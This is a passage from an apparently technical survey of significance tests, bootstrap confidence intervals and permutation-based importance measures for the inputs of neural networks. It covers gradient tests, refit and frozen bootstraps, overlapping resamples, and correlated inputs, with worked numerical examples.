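Plotting this for many values of $x$ shows where an input matters. Predicted charges rose with body mass index mainly when the index was between about 20 and 35. The effect of a fixed increase in age grew until about age 45 and then shrank. Separate plots for smokers and non-smokers showed that age had a much larger effect for young smokers than for young non-smokers, and that this effect shrank with age among smokers.

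For a yes-or-no input, the plot reduces to one number. Smoking raised predicted charges by $23,850 on average, almost exactly the coefficient in the linear regression. Smoking added more to the charges of people with a high body mass index, an interaction that the average does not show and the linear model left out.

An auditor can compute the same average for the hospital flag by querying a finished model, without access to its weights. Increases and decreases can cancel in this average, unlike in the average absolute change.

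The confidence bands on McInerney and Burke's plots come from $\hat\Sigma$, so they are unreliable whenever the Wald test is unreliable. The bands show how much the curve would vary between networks trained on different samples. The curve itself is exact for one fixed network and the cases in the file.

### The gradient test

A test based on the network's slopes avoids the problem of equivalent weights, because networks that make the same predictions have the same slopes. Horel and Giesecke (2020), in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, which came before their work on AICO, start from the true average outcome for given inputs, $f_0(x)$. Their null hypothesis is that its mean squared slope for input $j$ is zero:

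$$\lambda_j=E\Bigl[\Bigl(\frac{\partial f_0(X)}{\partial x_j}\Bigr)^2\Bigr]=0$$

They estimate $\lambda_j$ by the mean squared slope of the trained network. Mandel and Barnett later used the same statistic but compared it with retrained networks. Horel and Giesecke instead derive its distribution for large samples. The network's estimate $\hat\lambda_j$ shrinks towards zero when the null hypothesis is true, so they multiply it by a number that grows with the number of cases, $n$. With $d$ inputs, this multiplier is

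$$r_n^2=\Bigl(\frac{n}{\log n}\Bigr)^{\frac{d+1}{2d+1}}$$

For eight inputs and 100,000 cases it is about 122. The product then approximately follows

$$B^2\,\frac{\sum_i (a_{ij}^2/d_i^4)\,\chi^2_i}{\sum_i \chi^2_i/d_i^2}$$

Each $\chi^2_i$ is the square of an independent standard normal value. The constants $a_{ij}$ and $d_i$ come from writing functions of the inputs as sums of simple waves, and $B$ is an upper limit on the size of $f_0$ and its derivatives.

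The proof assumes a network with one hidden layer of S-shaped functions, such as the logistic, with bounded weights and a width that grows with the amount of data, but not too fast. It also assumes that training comes very close to the lowest possible squared error, that the true function is smooth, and that the inputs vary continuously and can take any combination of values in their ranges. It therefore does not cover yes-or-no inputs such as the hospital flag.

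To set the test's threshold, the analyst must draw random values from the limiting distribution. Horel and Giesecke try two methods. The series method cuts off the infinite sums after a few terms. It also needs $B$, which they estimate by training the network with columns of pure noise added to the data. An auditor of a finished network can't do this. The discretisation method generates 500 networks with random weights, gives each a random score whose spread depends on the size of its outputs, and records the mean squared slope of the network with the highest score. It repeats the scoring 10,000 times and uses the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the threshold.

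The simulation used eight independent inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1:

$$Y=8+X_1^2+X_2X_3+\cos X_4+e^{X_5X_6}+0.1X_7+\varepsilon$$

Input 8 has no effect, and the noise $\varepsilon$ has a standard deviation of only 0.01. On 250 data sets of 100,000 cases each, both versions always detected the seven relevant inputs. At the 5% level, the series method wrongly flagged input 8 in 35% of data sets, while the discretisation method never flagged it.

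Horel and Giesecke call the second result perfect, but a test with a true error rate of 5% would have flagged input 8 about 12 times in 250. The experiment also can't show whether the threshold is in the right place, because the inputs were too easy to separate. In the data set Horel and Giesecke report in detail, the weakest relevant input had a statistic of 0.0101 and the irrelevant one had 0.0000042. These values differ by a factor of 2,400, and any threshold between them would have separated the two inputs.

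The discretisation threshold depends only on the inputs and on how the analyst draws the random networks, not on the outcomes. Noisier outcomes would make the slopes for an irrelevant input larger without raising the threshold, so the low error rate may not carry over to ordinary data. A further simulation with correlated inputs flagged input 8 only once in 250 data sets, but the correlations were all between relevant inputs, so it did not test the harder case of an irrelevant input correlated with a relevant one.

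Horel and Giesecke also applied the test to 76,247 house sales in Merced County, California, using 68 inputs and a network with 150 hidden nodes. All the inputs were significant at the 5% level except four measures of the median change in prices. The test statistics are more informative. The previous sale price had the largest, at 1.64, followed by land area at 1.62 and month of sale at 1.34. The floor area of the house ranked only tenth, at 0.06.

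These data do not meet the conditions of the proof. The month of sale takes only 12 values. The inputs also include the assessed values of the land, the buildings and the total property. The total is normally the sum of the other two, so the three cannot vary freely.

Shen and colleagues offer a test with a much simpler limiting distribution, at the cost of a second training run. They train one network with the input and one without it, and compute

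$$\frac{n}{\hat\sigma^2}\bigl(\text{MSE}_{\text{without}}-\text{MSE}_{\text{with}}\bigr)$$

Here MSE is the mean squared error on the training data and $\hat\sigma^2$ is the estimated noise variance. If the input is irrelevant, the result follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for large samples. In simulations with 100 to 5,000 cases, the type I error rate was between 4.2% and 6.0%. Power was low for inputs that acted only through a product with another input. The test detected one of these in 8% of data sets with 1,000 cases and in 82% with 5,000.

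The good error rates depended on careful training. The larger network started from the smaller one's weights and took steps 300 times smaller. Shen and colleagues report that the step size is crucial, but they have no general rule for choosing it.

### A Bayesian alternative

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Full Bayesian Significance Testing for Neural Networks*, avoid large-sample formulas by training a network with a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single set of weights. They draw many sets of weights, compute the slope of the output with respect to an input under each, and measure how plausible a slope of zero is compared with other values. The test can be applied to one case or summarised over all cases. In a simulation with 100 inputs, half of them irrelevant, the method classified every input correctly with 10,000 cases. With 1,000 cases, 15% to 20% of the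 inputs it flagged were irrelevant. The method does not fix a type I error rate, and its result describes the specially trained network, not an ordinary network already in use.

### Which networks meet the assumptions

The Wald test suits small networks that have a few hidden nodes and are trained on tabular data until the loss stops falling, with many more cases than weights. The two-node insurance network has 21 weights and 1,338 cases, or about 64 cases per weight. A hospital's risk score with a dozen inputs and a few thousand records could be similar. But the house-price network has 10,501 weights and about 53,000 training cases, or about five cases per weight.

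Many modern networks have more weights than training cases. Suppose a network with a million weights fits 100,000 cases perfectly under squared error. Each case can contribute curvature in only one direction, so $H$ is flat in at least 900,000 directions. A ridge penalty would make $H$ invertible, but the formula would then give standard errors near zero in those flat directions. $H$ would also have a trillion entries.

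Training is another obstacle. Mandel and Barnett point out that much of the theory assumes the network has reached the best possible solution, which an analyst may be unable to verify. Large networks usually learn from small random batches, and developers often stop training early, so two runs on the same data can end with different weights. A formula based only on sampling error leaves out that variation.

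Some newer work relaxes these conditions. Fallahgoul, Franstianto and Lin (2024), in *Asset Pricing with Neural Networks*, extend the gradient test to networks with several hidden layers, but still require bounded weights, continuous inputs and smooth functions in the hidden nodes. The smoothness condition excludes the popular ReLU function, which has a kink because it replaces negative values with zero. Fallahgoul (2025), in *Scale-Insensitive Neural Network Significance Tests*, aims for a theory closer to current practice.

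*Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection* (2025) drops the requirement that training reach a minimum of the loss. Its method uses gradients to select inputs while limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of irrelevant inputs among those selected. The guarantee holds for large samples and depends on assumptions about the inputs, the starting weights and the strength of the real effects. The method also requires a first layer that connects every input to every node, which rules out many networks for images and text.

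## Bootstrap confidence intervals for the effect of an input

Large-sample formulas do not cover most modern networks, but an analyst can use the bootstrap, which needs no formula for how an estimate varies. "Bootstrap" can refer to two different procedures, and an audit may report the result of either as "the 95% confidence interval". The analyst can resample held-out cases and leave the network unchanged, which shows how precisely those cases determine this network's average effect. Or the analyst can resample the training data and train a new network each time, which shows how much the effect varies among the networks that the training procedure could have produced.

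### Resampling held-out cases with the network frozen

For the hospital flag, the frozen bootstrap has five steps:

1. Run each of the $N$ held-out patients through the network with the flag set to 1 and then to 0, and record the difference in predicted risk, $d_i$.
2. Average the differences to get $\bar d$.
3. Draw $N$ patients at random, putting each back before drawing the next, and average their differences.
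4. Repeat step 3 a few thousand times.
5. Take the middle 95% of these averages as the confidence interval.

The network runs only in step 1, so thousands of resamples take seconds.

Suppose the average difference across 400 patients is 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard error is 0.20/√400 = 0.01, so the interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.06. With this many patients, the bootstrap gives nearly the same interval as the formula. The interval describes the average effect of the flag in this network, for the population that the 400 patients represent.

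The average of 0.04 understates how much the flag changes many individual estimates, because the differences have a standard deviation of 0.20. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, setting the flag to 1 raises the predicted risk by more than 0.10 for 38% of patients and lowers it by more than 0.10 for another 24%. The average absolute change is then about 0.16, with an interval from 0.15 to 0.17. An auditor should usually report the average absolute change as well, which only requires recording $|d_i|$ in step 1.

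If an input is shuffled using values from the cases under test, resampling the finished differences repeats the error described earlier, in which the standard error came out at 0.025 instead of 0.049. The analyst can avoid this by resampling whole cases first and then shuffling within each resample, but must then rerun the network for each resample. For a median effect, sorting the effects gives an exact interval without resampling.

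### Training new networks on resampled data

The refit bootstrap takes much more computing:

1. Create a new training set of the same size from the original one.
2. Train a new network on it in exactly the way the developer trained the original, including any search for the best settings.
3. Measure the input's effect in the new network, using the same held-out cases each time.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until there are $B$ new networks, and examine the spread of their effects.

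Chang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Bootstrap*, review several ways to carry out step 1. The pairs bootstrap draws whole cases with replacement, so each outcome stays with its own inputs. The residual bootstrap keeps the inputs of every case and creates new outcomes. It takes the prediction for case $i$ and adds the residual (the outcome minus the prediction) of a randomly chosen case $k$:

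$$Y_i^*=\hat f(x_i)+\hat\varepsilon_k$$

The wild bootstrap keeps each case's own residual but multiplies it by a random number $\xi_i$ with mean 0 and variance 1, such as +1 or −1 with equal probability:

$$Y_i^*=\hat f(x_i)+\xi_i\,\hat\varepsilon_i$$

Suppose a network predicts that a patient's care will cost \$5,000 and it actually costs \$6,200, so the residual is \$1,200. The residual bootstrap might add another patient's residual of −\$300 to the prediction, making the new outcome \$4,700. The wild bootstrap adds or subtracts the patient's own residual, giving \$6,200 or \$3,800. The pairs bootstrap keeps the outcome at \$6,200 but may include the patient twice or not at all.

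The residual bootstrap assumes that errors are about equally large for all kinds of cases, which is wrong if the costs of very sick patients vary more. The wild bootstrap does not need that assumption. Both methods treat the network's predictions as the truth, and both understate the uncertainty if the network overfits. If it fits its training data perfectly, the residuals are zero and every new data set is identical to the original. Neither method suits a yes-or-no outcome, since adding a residual to a predicted risk rarely gives exactly 0 or 1. The pairs bootstrap has none of these problems and is the usual choice for networks, but a typical resample contains only about 63% of the original cases, some of them several times.

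Suppose the developer trains five new networks in this way, and the flag's average effects in them are 0.04, 0.01, 0.07, −0.01 and 0.06. The mean and standard deviation of these effects are both 0.034. This spread is more than three times the frozen standard error of 0.01, so it comes mostly from real differences between the networks rather than from the limited number of held-out patients.

For the deployed network, the estimate is still 0.04, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.06. A developer cannot defend that network by pointing to another in which the effect was −0.01. But the hospital may plan to retrain the model. Treating the five effects as draws from a normal distribution gives a 95% range of −0.07 to 0.14 for a sixth network. The average effect over many retrained networks has a narrower interval, from −0.01 to 0.08. Five networks are too few for precise limits, but they are enough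 to show that the deployed network's interval is far too narrow to predict the effect in the next one.

The five networks differ in both their training data and their random starting weights. To separate these two causes of spread in the input's effect, the developer can also train several networks on the original data with different starting weights. If the effect varies just as much across these networks, most of the spread comes from chance in training, and averaging several networks may reduce it.

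### Bootstrap tests for selecting inputs

Economists took up the refit bootstrap early. White and Racine (2001), in *Statistical inference, the bootstrap, and neural-network modeling*, proposed tests of whether an input, or a group of inputs, belongs in a network. The test statistic is the mean squared slope that Mandel and Barnett later used, summed over the inputs in the group. If the true slopes are all zero, the statistic times the number of cases follows a distribution that has no standard table, so they approximate it by resampling. They describe the test's error rate and power in a small simulation as reasonable. Applying the test to foreign exchange rates, they found information that could improve predictions, but the relationships changed over time, so an input that was relevant over a whole period may be of little use at the end of it.

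In *Weak-Form Market Efficiency of the Brazilian Exchange Rate*, Palma and Sartoris (2016) applied the test to 179 monthly exchange rates between the Brazilian real and the US dollar. They tried networks with one to ten past months as inputs and one to ten hidden nodes, with ten random starts for each combination. They chose one past month and two hidden nodes, using a criterion that penalises extra weights. They concluded that past changes in the rate help to predict the next one, which contradicts the hypothesis that the market is efficient. Searching over 1,000 trained networks adds uncertainty, because different data might have led to a different choice. A bootstrap accounts for this only if it repeats the search in every resample.

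Testing many inputs raises the risk of a false positive. If an analyst tests ten irrelevant inputs separately at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 40%. Statisticians call this chance the familywise error rate. La Rocca and Perna (2022), in *Opening the Black Box*, aim to keep it at or below 10% with a procedure that tests all the inputs together:

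1. Train a network and compute the mean squared slope $T_j$ for every input.
2. Train $B$ networks on pairs-bootstrap samples, and compute the mean squared slopes $T_j^b$ in each.
3. For each resample, find the largest value of $T_j^b-T_j$ among the inputs.
4. Use the 90th percentile of these largest values as a threshold, and select every input whose $T_j$ exceeds it.
5. Set the selected inputs aside and repeat steps 3 and 4 with the others, until no further input passes.

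The estimated effects of the strongest inputs usually vary most between resamples, so removing those inputs from the comparison lowers the threshold, and the analyst can test the weaker inputs again. The analyst must first put all the inputs on a common scale, because the same threshold can't be used for a slope per dollar and a slope per year of age.

La Rocca and Perna tested the procedure on three formulas with ten inputs each, three to five of them relevant. They generated one data set of 300 cases and one of 1,000 from each formula and used 1,999 resamples. The procedure selected exactly the right inputs for all six data sets. A larger simulation varied the number of hidden nodes from two to eight and used three strengths of penalty on large weights. It used 500 data sets per setting and 999 resamples per data set, so it required training about 63 million networks, which is feasible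 only when the networks are tiny.

The results depended on the size of the network. Two hidden nodes were too few to represent one formula, a wave that spread out from a central point, so the procedure failed to identify the relevant inputs even with more data. Too many nodes also caused errors, mainly with 300 cases, but a stronger penalty restored good results. In another formula, the hardest input to detect had a U-shaped effect.

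For the selected inputs, La Rocca and Perna also compute a confidence interval for the mean absolute slope, $\hat\theta$. They do not use the percentile interval. Instead, they subtract the quantiles of the bootstrap errors, $\hat\theta^b-\hat\theta$, from the estimate. For a 90% interval, with $q_{0.05}$ and $q_{0.95}$ as the 5th and 95th percentiles of those errors, this gives

$$\bigl[\hat\theta-q_{0.95},\ \hat\theta-q_{0.05}\bigr]$$

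Suppose the original network has a mean absolute slope of 0.40, and the middle 90% of the refitted networks have values between 0.35 and 0.52. Subtracting 0.40 from these values gives errors from −0.05 to 0.12, and subtracting those errors from 0.40 gives an interval of 0.28 to 0.45. The percentile interval would be 0.35 to 0.52. The difference matters because random errors in the slopes cannot cancel once the analyst takes absolute values, so they raise the average. Refitting on resampled data adds a second round of such errors. Subtracting the errors corrects for this upward bias, whereas the percentile interval includes the bias from both rounds.

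### Equally accurate networks that rely on different inputs

La Rocca and Perna start training each new network from the original network's weights. This makes training faster and more stable, but it also keeps the new networks close to the original solution. Their interval therefore leaves out any differences in how networks trained from other starting weights would use the inputs.

They see little danger in this. Citing earlier work, they write that if a network predicts accurately, its slopes do not depend on how it was trained. The two-input example is a counterexample. Its network explains 97.5% of the variance in the outcome with a slope of 0.5 for $X_2$, but the best model's slope is zero. As the earlier discussion of Fisher, Rudin and Dominici's *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* showed, linear models at least as accurate as this network can have any weight on $X_2$ from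 −0.51 to 0.51.

A refit bootstrap may show none of this. If the analyst fits linear models by ordinary least squares, every resample gives a weight of exactly 1 on $X_1$ and 0 on $X_2$, because the outcome has no noise, so the interval for the weight on $X_2$ has zero width. But a developer who penalises large weights may deploy a model much closer to an even split, because the penalty is smaller when correlated inputs share the weight. The refit interval describes only the training procedure used in the refits, so an analyst whose procedure differs slightly from the developer's can get a narrow interval around the wrong value.

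The range across all accurate models covers models that ordinary training would rarely produce, so it does not predict how much the next trained network will rely on the input. A developer can use it to check whether an accurate model exists that relies less on the input.

### How often bootstrap intervals contain the true value

Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the true value. Researchers measure it on simulated data, where they know that value. Several recent studies measure coverage for neural networks' predictions rather than for the effects of their inputs.

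Madrid Padilla, Madrid Padilla and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Interval Construction and Conditional Variance Estimation with Dense ReLU Networks*, simulated five formulas with two to ten inputs and between 20,000 and 100,000 cases. They wanted intervals for the true average outcome at a new combination of inputs. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 nodes. For each setting, they generated 100 data sets and checked the intervals at 100 new points per data set:

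| Intended coverage | Pairs bootstrap | Simple residual bootstrap | Their own method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 77–97% | 33–53% | 90–92% |
| 95% | 53–96% | 13–39% | 95–96% |
| 99% | 45–97% | 15–45% | 99–100% |

Madrid Padilla and colleagues attribute the poor results to bias. A network tends to flatten sharp peaks in the true function, and networks trained on resampled data flatten them too. Their predictions therefore cluster around the wrong value, so the interval can be narrow but centered in the wrong place. Madrid Padilla and colleagues' own method averages 1,000 refitted networks and adds a margin based on prediction errors in separate data.

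Some of the figures are hard to explain. In one of the simulations with 20,000 cases, the coverage of the pairs bootstrap fell from 89% for 90% intervals to 45% for 99% intervals, and the intervals became narrower. A 99% interval computed from the same refitted networks as a 90% interval is at least as wide and contains the truth at least as often, so the runs must have differed in something besides the confidence level. The study is good evidence that bootstrap intervals can fail badly, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often they do.

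*Deep Bootstrap* reports better results. Chang and colleagues train a diffusion model, a network that generates random samples, to produce plausible outcomes for given inputs. They attach newly generated outcomes to the original inputs, retrain, and repeat the process 200 times. In five simulations with five or ten inputs and roughly 100,000 to 200,000 training cases, 95% intervals for the true average outcome had coverage of 93.8% to 94.8%.

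This coverage was measured across 2,500 test points for one fitted model, not many data sets. Errors at nearby points tend to be correlated, so a single run cannot show how much coverage would vary between runs. The proof that the intervals are valid also assumes that the bootstrap errors have the same distribution as the real errors in large samples, which is the hardest part to establish.

*Constructing Prediction Intervals with Neural Networks* (Contarino, Schubert Kabban and colleagues, 2022) studies intervals for individual outcomes, which must also allow for the scatter of outcomes around their average. Suppose refitted networks' predictions of one patient's costs have a standard deviation of \$300, and actual costs scatter around the average with a standard deviation of \$4,000. The 95% confidence interval for the average extends about \$590 either side of the prediction, but the interval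 for this patient's costs extends 1.96 × √(300² + 4,000²), or about \$7,900. The paper compares 20 methods on 11 data sets. Cross-conformal prediction gave the best compromise between accuracy and computing time. Instead of bootstrapping, it sets the width of the interval from errors on cases left out of training.

Coverage for effects can differ from coverage for predictions, because an effect is the difference between two predictions. If both predictions are 0.05 too low, the errors cancel. If one is 0.05 too low and the other is 0.05 too high, the effect is wrong by 0.10. This bias matters to a scientist who wants to know an input's true effect on the outcome. It does not invalidate the frozen interval, because an auditor of a fixed network wants to know how the input affects the network's predictions, even if those predictions are wrong.

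### Copies of the same case in training and test data

Drawing with replacement produces duplicates, so if the analyst then splits the resampled data into training and test parts, copies of the same case can land in both. In ten-fold cross-validation on a bootstrap sample, which uses each tenth of the data in turn as the test part, about 59% of the test cases have a copy in the training part.

Cross-validation on a bootstrap sample can make an overfitted model look better than a correct one, as Ohlendorff, Munch and colleagues (2026) show in *Cheap subsampling bootstrap confidence intervals with applications to longitudinal causal inference*. They simulated 1,000 cases with one input and compared an overfitted random forest with a model of the correct form. On a bootstrap sample, the forest had a cross-validated AUC of 0.648 and the correct model 0.569. When they instead drew 632 cases without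 replacement, the forest's AUC fell to 0.551, just below the correct model's 0.561.

Overfitting also inflates the importance scores of irrelevant inputs. An overfitted network predicts the copies too well by using the exact values of all their inputs, including irrelevant ones, so shuffling an irrelevant input raises the loss.

To prevent this, the analyst can set the test cases aside before resampling, or test each network only on the cases that its resample left out. Ohlendorff and colleagues prefer to draw smaller samples without replacement. They compute the estimate $\hat\psi$ on all $n$ cases and again on each of $B$ subsamples of size $m$. The interval is

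$$\hat\psi\pm t_B\sqrt{\frac{m}{n-m}}\;S,\qquad S=\sqrt{\frac1B\sum_{b=1}^{B}(\hat\psi_b-\hat\psi)^2}$$

Here $t_B$ is a quantile of the t-distribution with $B$ degrees of freedom. The square root containing $m$ corrects for the overlap between each subsample and the full data. Suppose an input's effect is 0.04 in a network trained on all the data, and 0.05, 0.03, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.02 in networks trained on subsamples containing 80% of the data. Then $S$ is 0.014, the overlap factor is √(0.8/0.2) = 2, and $t_5$ is 2.57, so the interval is −0.03 to 0.11. The five subsample estimates alone, which range from 0.02 to 0.06, would make the effect look much more certain.

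A method that needs so few refits is attractive for networks that are slow to train. In simulations with 250 to 8,000 cases, 95% intervals covered the true value 92.2% to 95.8% of the time, even with only five subsamples, although these intervals were about a quarter wider than those from a standard formula. But those simulations estimated a patient's risk with simple regression models. The theory requires an estimate that behaves like an average over cases when the sample is large, and nobody has shown that the effect of an input in a retrained network generally does.

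### Overlapping resamples that make intervals too narrow

Analysts often split the data at random many times, train a network on each training set, measure an input's importance on each test set, and compute a confidence interval using the usual formula for the standard error of a mean. That formula assumes the results are independent, but they are correlated because the training sets overlap heavily, so the interval can be far too narrow.

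The software that Burk and colleagues describe offers a correction that Nadeau and Bengio published in 2003. With $J$ splits and a standard deviation of $s$ between their results, the standard error becomes

$$s\sqrt{\frac1J+\frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}$$

Suppose 15 splits, each with 80% of the cases for training and 20% for testing, give an average importance of 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.02. The usual standard error is 0.02/√15 = 0.005, and the 95% interval runs from 0.019 to 0.041. The corrected standard error is 0.02 × √(1/15 + 1/4) = 0.011, and the interval runs from 0.006 to 0.054. With thousands of splits, the usual standard error would shrink towards zero, but the corrected one would never fall below 0.010, because more splits do not add cases.

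The correction relies on a rough estimate of how strongly the results depend on each other. Burk and colleagues cite advice to use it with 10 to 15 resamples for permutation importance, and other advice to use 25 splits with 90% of the cases in training. They note that nobody has specifically studied the correction for dropping an input and refitting.

The resulting interval estimates how much the networks produced by a training procedure rely on an input on average, not how much the deployed network relies on it. Burk and colleagues call this average reliance learner importance.

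### Importance measures that break down at zero

Even a correct resampling scheme can fail when the true importance is zero. Suppose an analyst measures importance as the square of an effect, $e^2$, so that increases and decreases both count. A small error $\delta$ in the estimated effect changes the square by about $2e\delta$. If the true effect is zero, this term vanishes and the usual large-sample approximations no longer hold.

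Two methods applied to the same resamples can then err in opposite directions. A squared effect is almost never exactly zero in a resample, so the percentile interval for an irrelevant input almost always lies entirely above zero, and the input looks significant. The subtraction method rejects too rarely. If the estimated effect is normally distributed around zero, a one-sided test at the 5% level rejects only when the estimate is about four standard errors from zero, which happens in 0.007% of data sets. At the 10% level, the test rejects in 0.2% of data sets. La Rocca and Perna's procedure uses a similar subtraction with squared slopes, so it probably makes far fewer false selections than its 10% limit allows and overlooks weak inputs as a result.

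Measures based on differences in loss can instead produce too many false positives. Dai and colleagues found false positive rates of up to 19% for a 5% test. In *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2026) explain that the normal approximation breaks down for both refitting without an input and conditional permutation, because the main term in the estimate's sampling error vanishes when the input carries no extra information about the outcome. They point out that an earlier test for conditional permutation relied on the approximation without allowing for this.

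To address this, they correct the estimated variance, which serves the same purpose as the noise that Dai and colleagues add. Testing whether importance exceeds a positive tolerance also helps, because the approximations are more accurate away from zero.

An auditor can largely avoid the problem by keeping the network fixed and averaging the absolute changes in its output. This measure is an ordinary average over cases, and its true value is zero only if the output practically never responds to the input.

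## Correlated inputs and unrealistic test cases

The average change in a fixed network's output depends on which altered cases the auditor runs through it. Suppose half of the patients in a file are men, and the auditor shuffles the column that records pregnancy. About half of the pregnancies then belong to men. Hooker and Mentch (2019) use this example to explain the problem with unrestricted shuffling in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, the first version of *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*. The training data contained no pregnant men, so the network has to extrapolate, which means producing an output for a combination of inputs unlike any in that data. Training did nothing to make such an output sensible.

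An importance score can mostly reflect how a network extrapolates to unrealistic inputs. Suppose two blood tests, each with mean 0 and variance 1, have a correlation of 0.95. They differ by more than 1 in only 0.16% of patients, but shuffling either column raises that share to 48%. If the outcome equals $X_1$, a network that outputs $X_1+\max(0,|X_1-X_2|-1)$ has a mean squared error of only 0.00002 on real patients. Shuffling $X_2$ raises the error to 0.56, and nearly all of that increase comes from combinations of test results that real patients almost never have.

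### Networks and forests on one test case

Hooker and Mentch built a test case in which each input's true effect is known. The outcome is a weighted sum of ten inputs plus a little noise, and each input is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Inputs 1 to 5 have a coefficient of 1, input 6 has 0, and inputs 7 to 10 have 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. The inputs are independent except for the first two, which are correlated. Hooker and Mentch generated these two by converting correlated normal values to the 0-to-1 scale (a Gaussian copula).

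They trained random forests, linear models and networks with 20 hidden nodes on 2,000 cases, and repeated this 50 times. With independent inputs, free shuffling ranked the inputs correctly in all three kinds of model. With a correlation of 0.9, the networks and forests ranked inputs 1 and 2 above inputs 3 to 5, which have the same coefficient, and often above input 9, which has a larger one. The linear models still ranked them correctly. More data reduced the distortion, but when the correlation was strong, some remained even with 5,000 cases. The researchers measured importance on the training data, so the results may differ somewhat on held-out cases.

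A smaller simulation suggests why the networks went wrong. Only one of two correlated inputs affected the outcome, and 100 networks trained on such data agreed closely near the training cases but disagreed more the farther they were tested from them. Where there are no training cases, one network may therefore respond strongly to the irrelevant input while another hardly responds.

Borgonovo and colleagues reran the ten-input test case and got a different result for networks. Their networks explained about 99% of the variance on new data, and free shuffling gave inputs 1 and 2 nearly the same scores at a correlation of 0.9 as at zero, whereas the forests' scores rose. A network that has learned the true straight-line formula extrapolates correctly, so how badly free shuffling misleads depends on the network.

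Borgonovo and colleagues found a much worse case in data on Boston house values, using a linear regression that included products of pairs of inputs. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised the squared error by about 220, whereas always guessing the average house value would give an error of only 84, the variance of the values. For one house with a recorded value of 8.8, the model predicted −1,000 for one of the altered copies used to compute Shapley values.

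When the researchers restricted the shuffling to plausible values, the increase dropped from 220 to 0.72. This drop doesn't prove extrapolation by itself, because plausible replacements are also closer to the original values and so change the output less. The absurd predictions are better evidence of extrapolation.

### False positives that extrapolation does not explain

Mandel and Barnett measured how correlation affects their refit test, which compares a network's slopes with those of networks trained on shuffled data. They simulated 500 cases with eight inputs, and tested one that had no effect on the outcome. To make the correlations realistic, they copied them from two questionnaires in their concussion study. The last column below gives the rate one would expect from the same kind of test in a linear model, if every pair of inputs had the average correlation:

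| Average size of correlation | False positives at the 5% level | Expected in a linear model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.13 | 9% | 6% |
| 0.60 | 32% | 19% |

The false positives arise because correlation makes it harder for training to separate one input's effect from the others', so the slope for an irrelevant input varies more from sample to sample. Shuffling removes the correlation and gives the comparison networks steadier slopes, which makes the original slope look unusually large. Unrealistic test cases are not the cause, because the test retrains the network after each shuffle, so no network has to handle cases unlike its training data.

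This accounts for about half of the excess at high correlation. The penalty on large weights probably adds to it, because a penalised network tends to share an effect among correlated inputs, and so uses the irrelevant input. Mandel and Barnett are right to count a rejection as an error about the outcome, but it would be a correct finding about the network.

Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, show that the same thing happens in fixed-model tests. They work out what free shuffling measures when the model is linear and the tested input is irrelevant. With only one other input, of variance 1 and correlation $\rho$ with the tested one, the rise in squared error approaches

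$$2\,\hat w_j\,\rho\,(w-\hat w)$$

as the number of test cases grows. Here $\hat w_j$ is the model's weight on the irrelevant input, and $w$ and $\hat w$ are the true and fitted weights on the other one. For the earlier two-input example this gives 2 × 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, as before. Collecting more test cases does not shrink the figure, because the weights are fixed. A linear model extrapolates a linear relationship without difficulty, so the rise appears because the irrelevant input is standing in for part of the other one.

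Chamma and colleagues compared free and conditional shuffling in deep networks. They simulated 300 cases with 100 inputs in ten blocks, and varied the correlation within blocks from 0 to 0.8. Free shuffling flagged irrelevant inputs more often as the correlation increased, while conditional shuffling kept the type I error rate at 5%. The two methods were almost equally good at ranking relevant inputs above irrelevant ones. With a correlation of 0.8 and 100 to 1,000 cases, only conditional shuffling controlled the error rate across five kinds of outcome.

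They also predicted the ages of 8,357 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large British health study. Sixty-six brain measurements tested as important under free shuffling, but 16 of these did not under conditional shuffling. Nobody knows which of the 16 carry extra information about age, so this disagreement doesn't show which method is correct.

### Conditional replacement step by step

To keep altered cases realistic, the analyst can change only the part of an input that the other inputs do not predict. The version that Chamma and colleagues use has five steps:

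1. Train a simple model, such as a random forest, to predict the input from the other inputs.
2. For each held-out case, record the predicted value and the residual.
3. Shuffle the residuals across cases.
4. Add each shuffled residual to the prediction for its new case to get the replacement value.
5. Run the network on the altered cases, and test the rises in loss case by case, as described earlier for other replacements.

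Suppose the model predicts a blood pressure of 95 for a child and 145 for a pensioner, and the actual values are 99 and 139. The residuals are 4 and −6. Swapping them gives the child 95 − 6 = 89 and the pensioner 145 + 4 = 149, both plausible. Shuffling the actual values freely could have given the child 139.

For a yes-or-no input such as the hospital flag, the analyst can instead predict each patient's probability of being at hospital A and draw a new flag with that probability.

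The procedure assumes that residuals have the same spread for all kinds of cases. If blood pressure varies more among pensioners than among children, some children will receive deviations that are too large. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* that the replacement values approach the correct distribution if this assumption holds and the predictions become accurate as the amount of data grows. Normally distributed inputs satisfy the assumption.

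Borgonovo and colleagues point out that residual shuffling can also produce values outside the possible range. If an input lies between 0 and 1, a prediction of 0.97 plus a residual of 0.08 gives 1.05. They therefore convert each input's values to a normal scale by rank, shuffle the residuals on that scale, and convert the results back. No result can then exceed the highest value in the data. They prove that the altered cases follow the same distribution as the real ones if a Gaussian copula describes the inputs.

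Neither version can handle every kind of dependence. Suppose two inputs are the coordinates of points on a circle centered at the origin. Given one coordinate, the other has two equally likely values, equal in size and opposite in sign, so the best prediction is always zero. The residuals are then the original values, so shuffling them is the same as free shuffling, and almost every altered point lies off the circle.

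### What the refinements guarantee

If the analyst knows the exact distribution of an input given the others, a conditional randomisation test controls the type I error rate for any number of cases. The analyst computes a statistic on the real data, draws many replacement columns from the known distribution, and counts how often they give a statistic at least as large. The original version retrains the model for every draw (Reyero Lobo, Thirion and Neuvial, 2026, *Semi-knockoffs*). The holdout randomisation test of Tansey and colleagues avoids retraining by rerunning one network on held-out cases.

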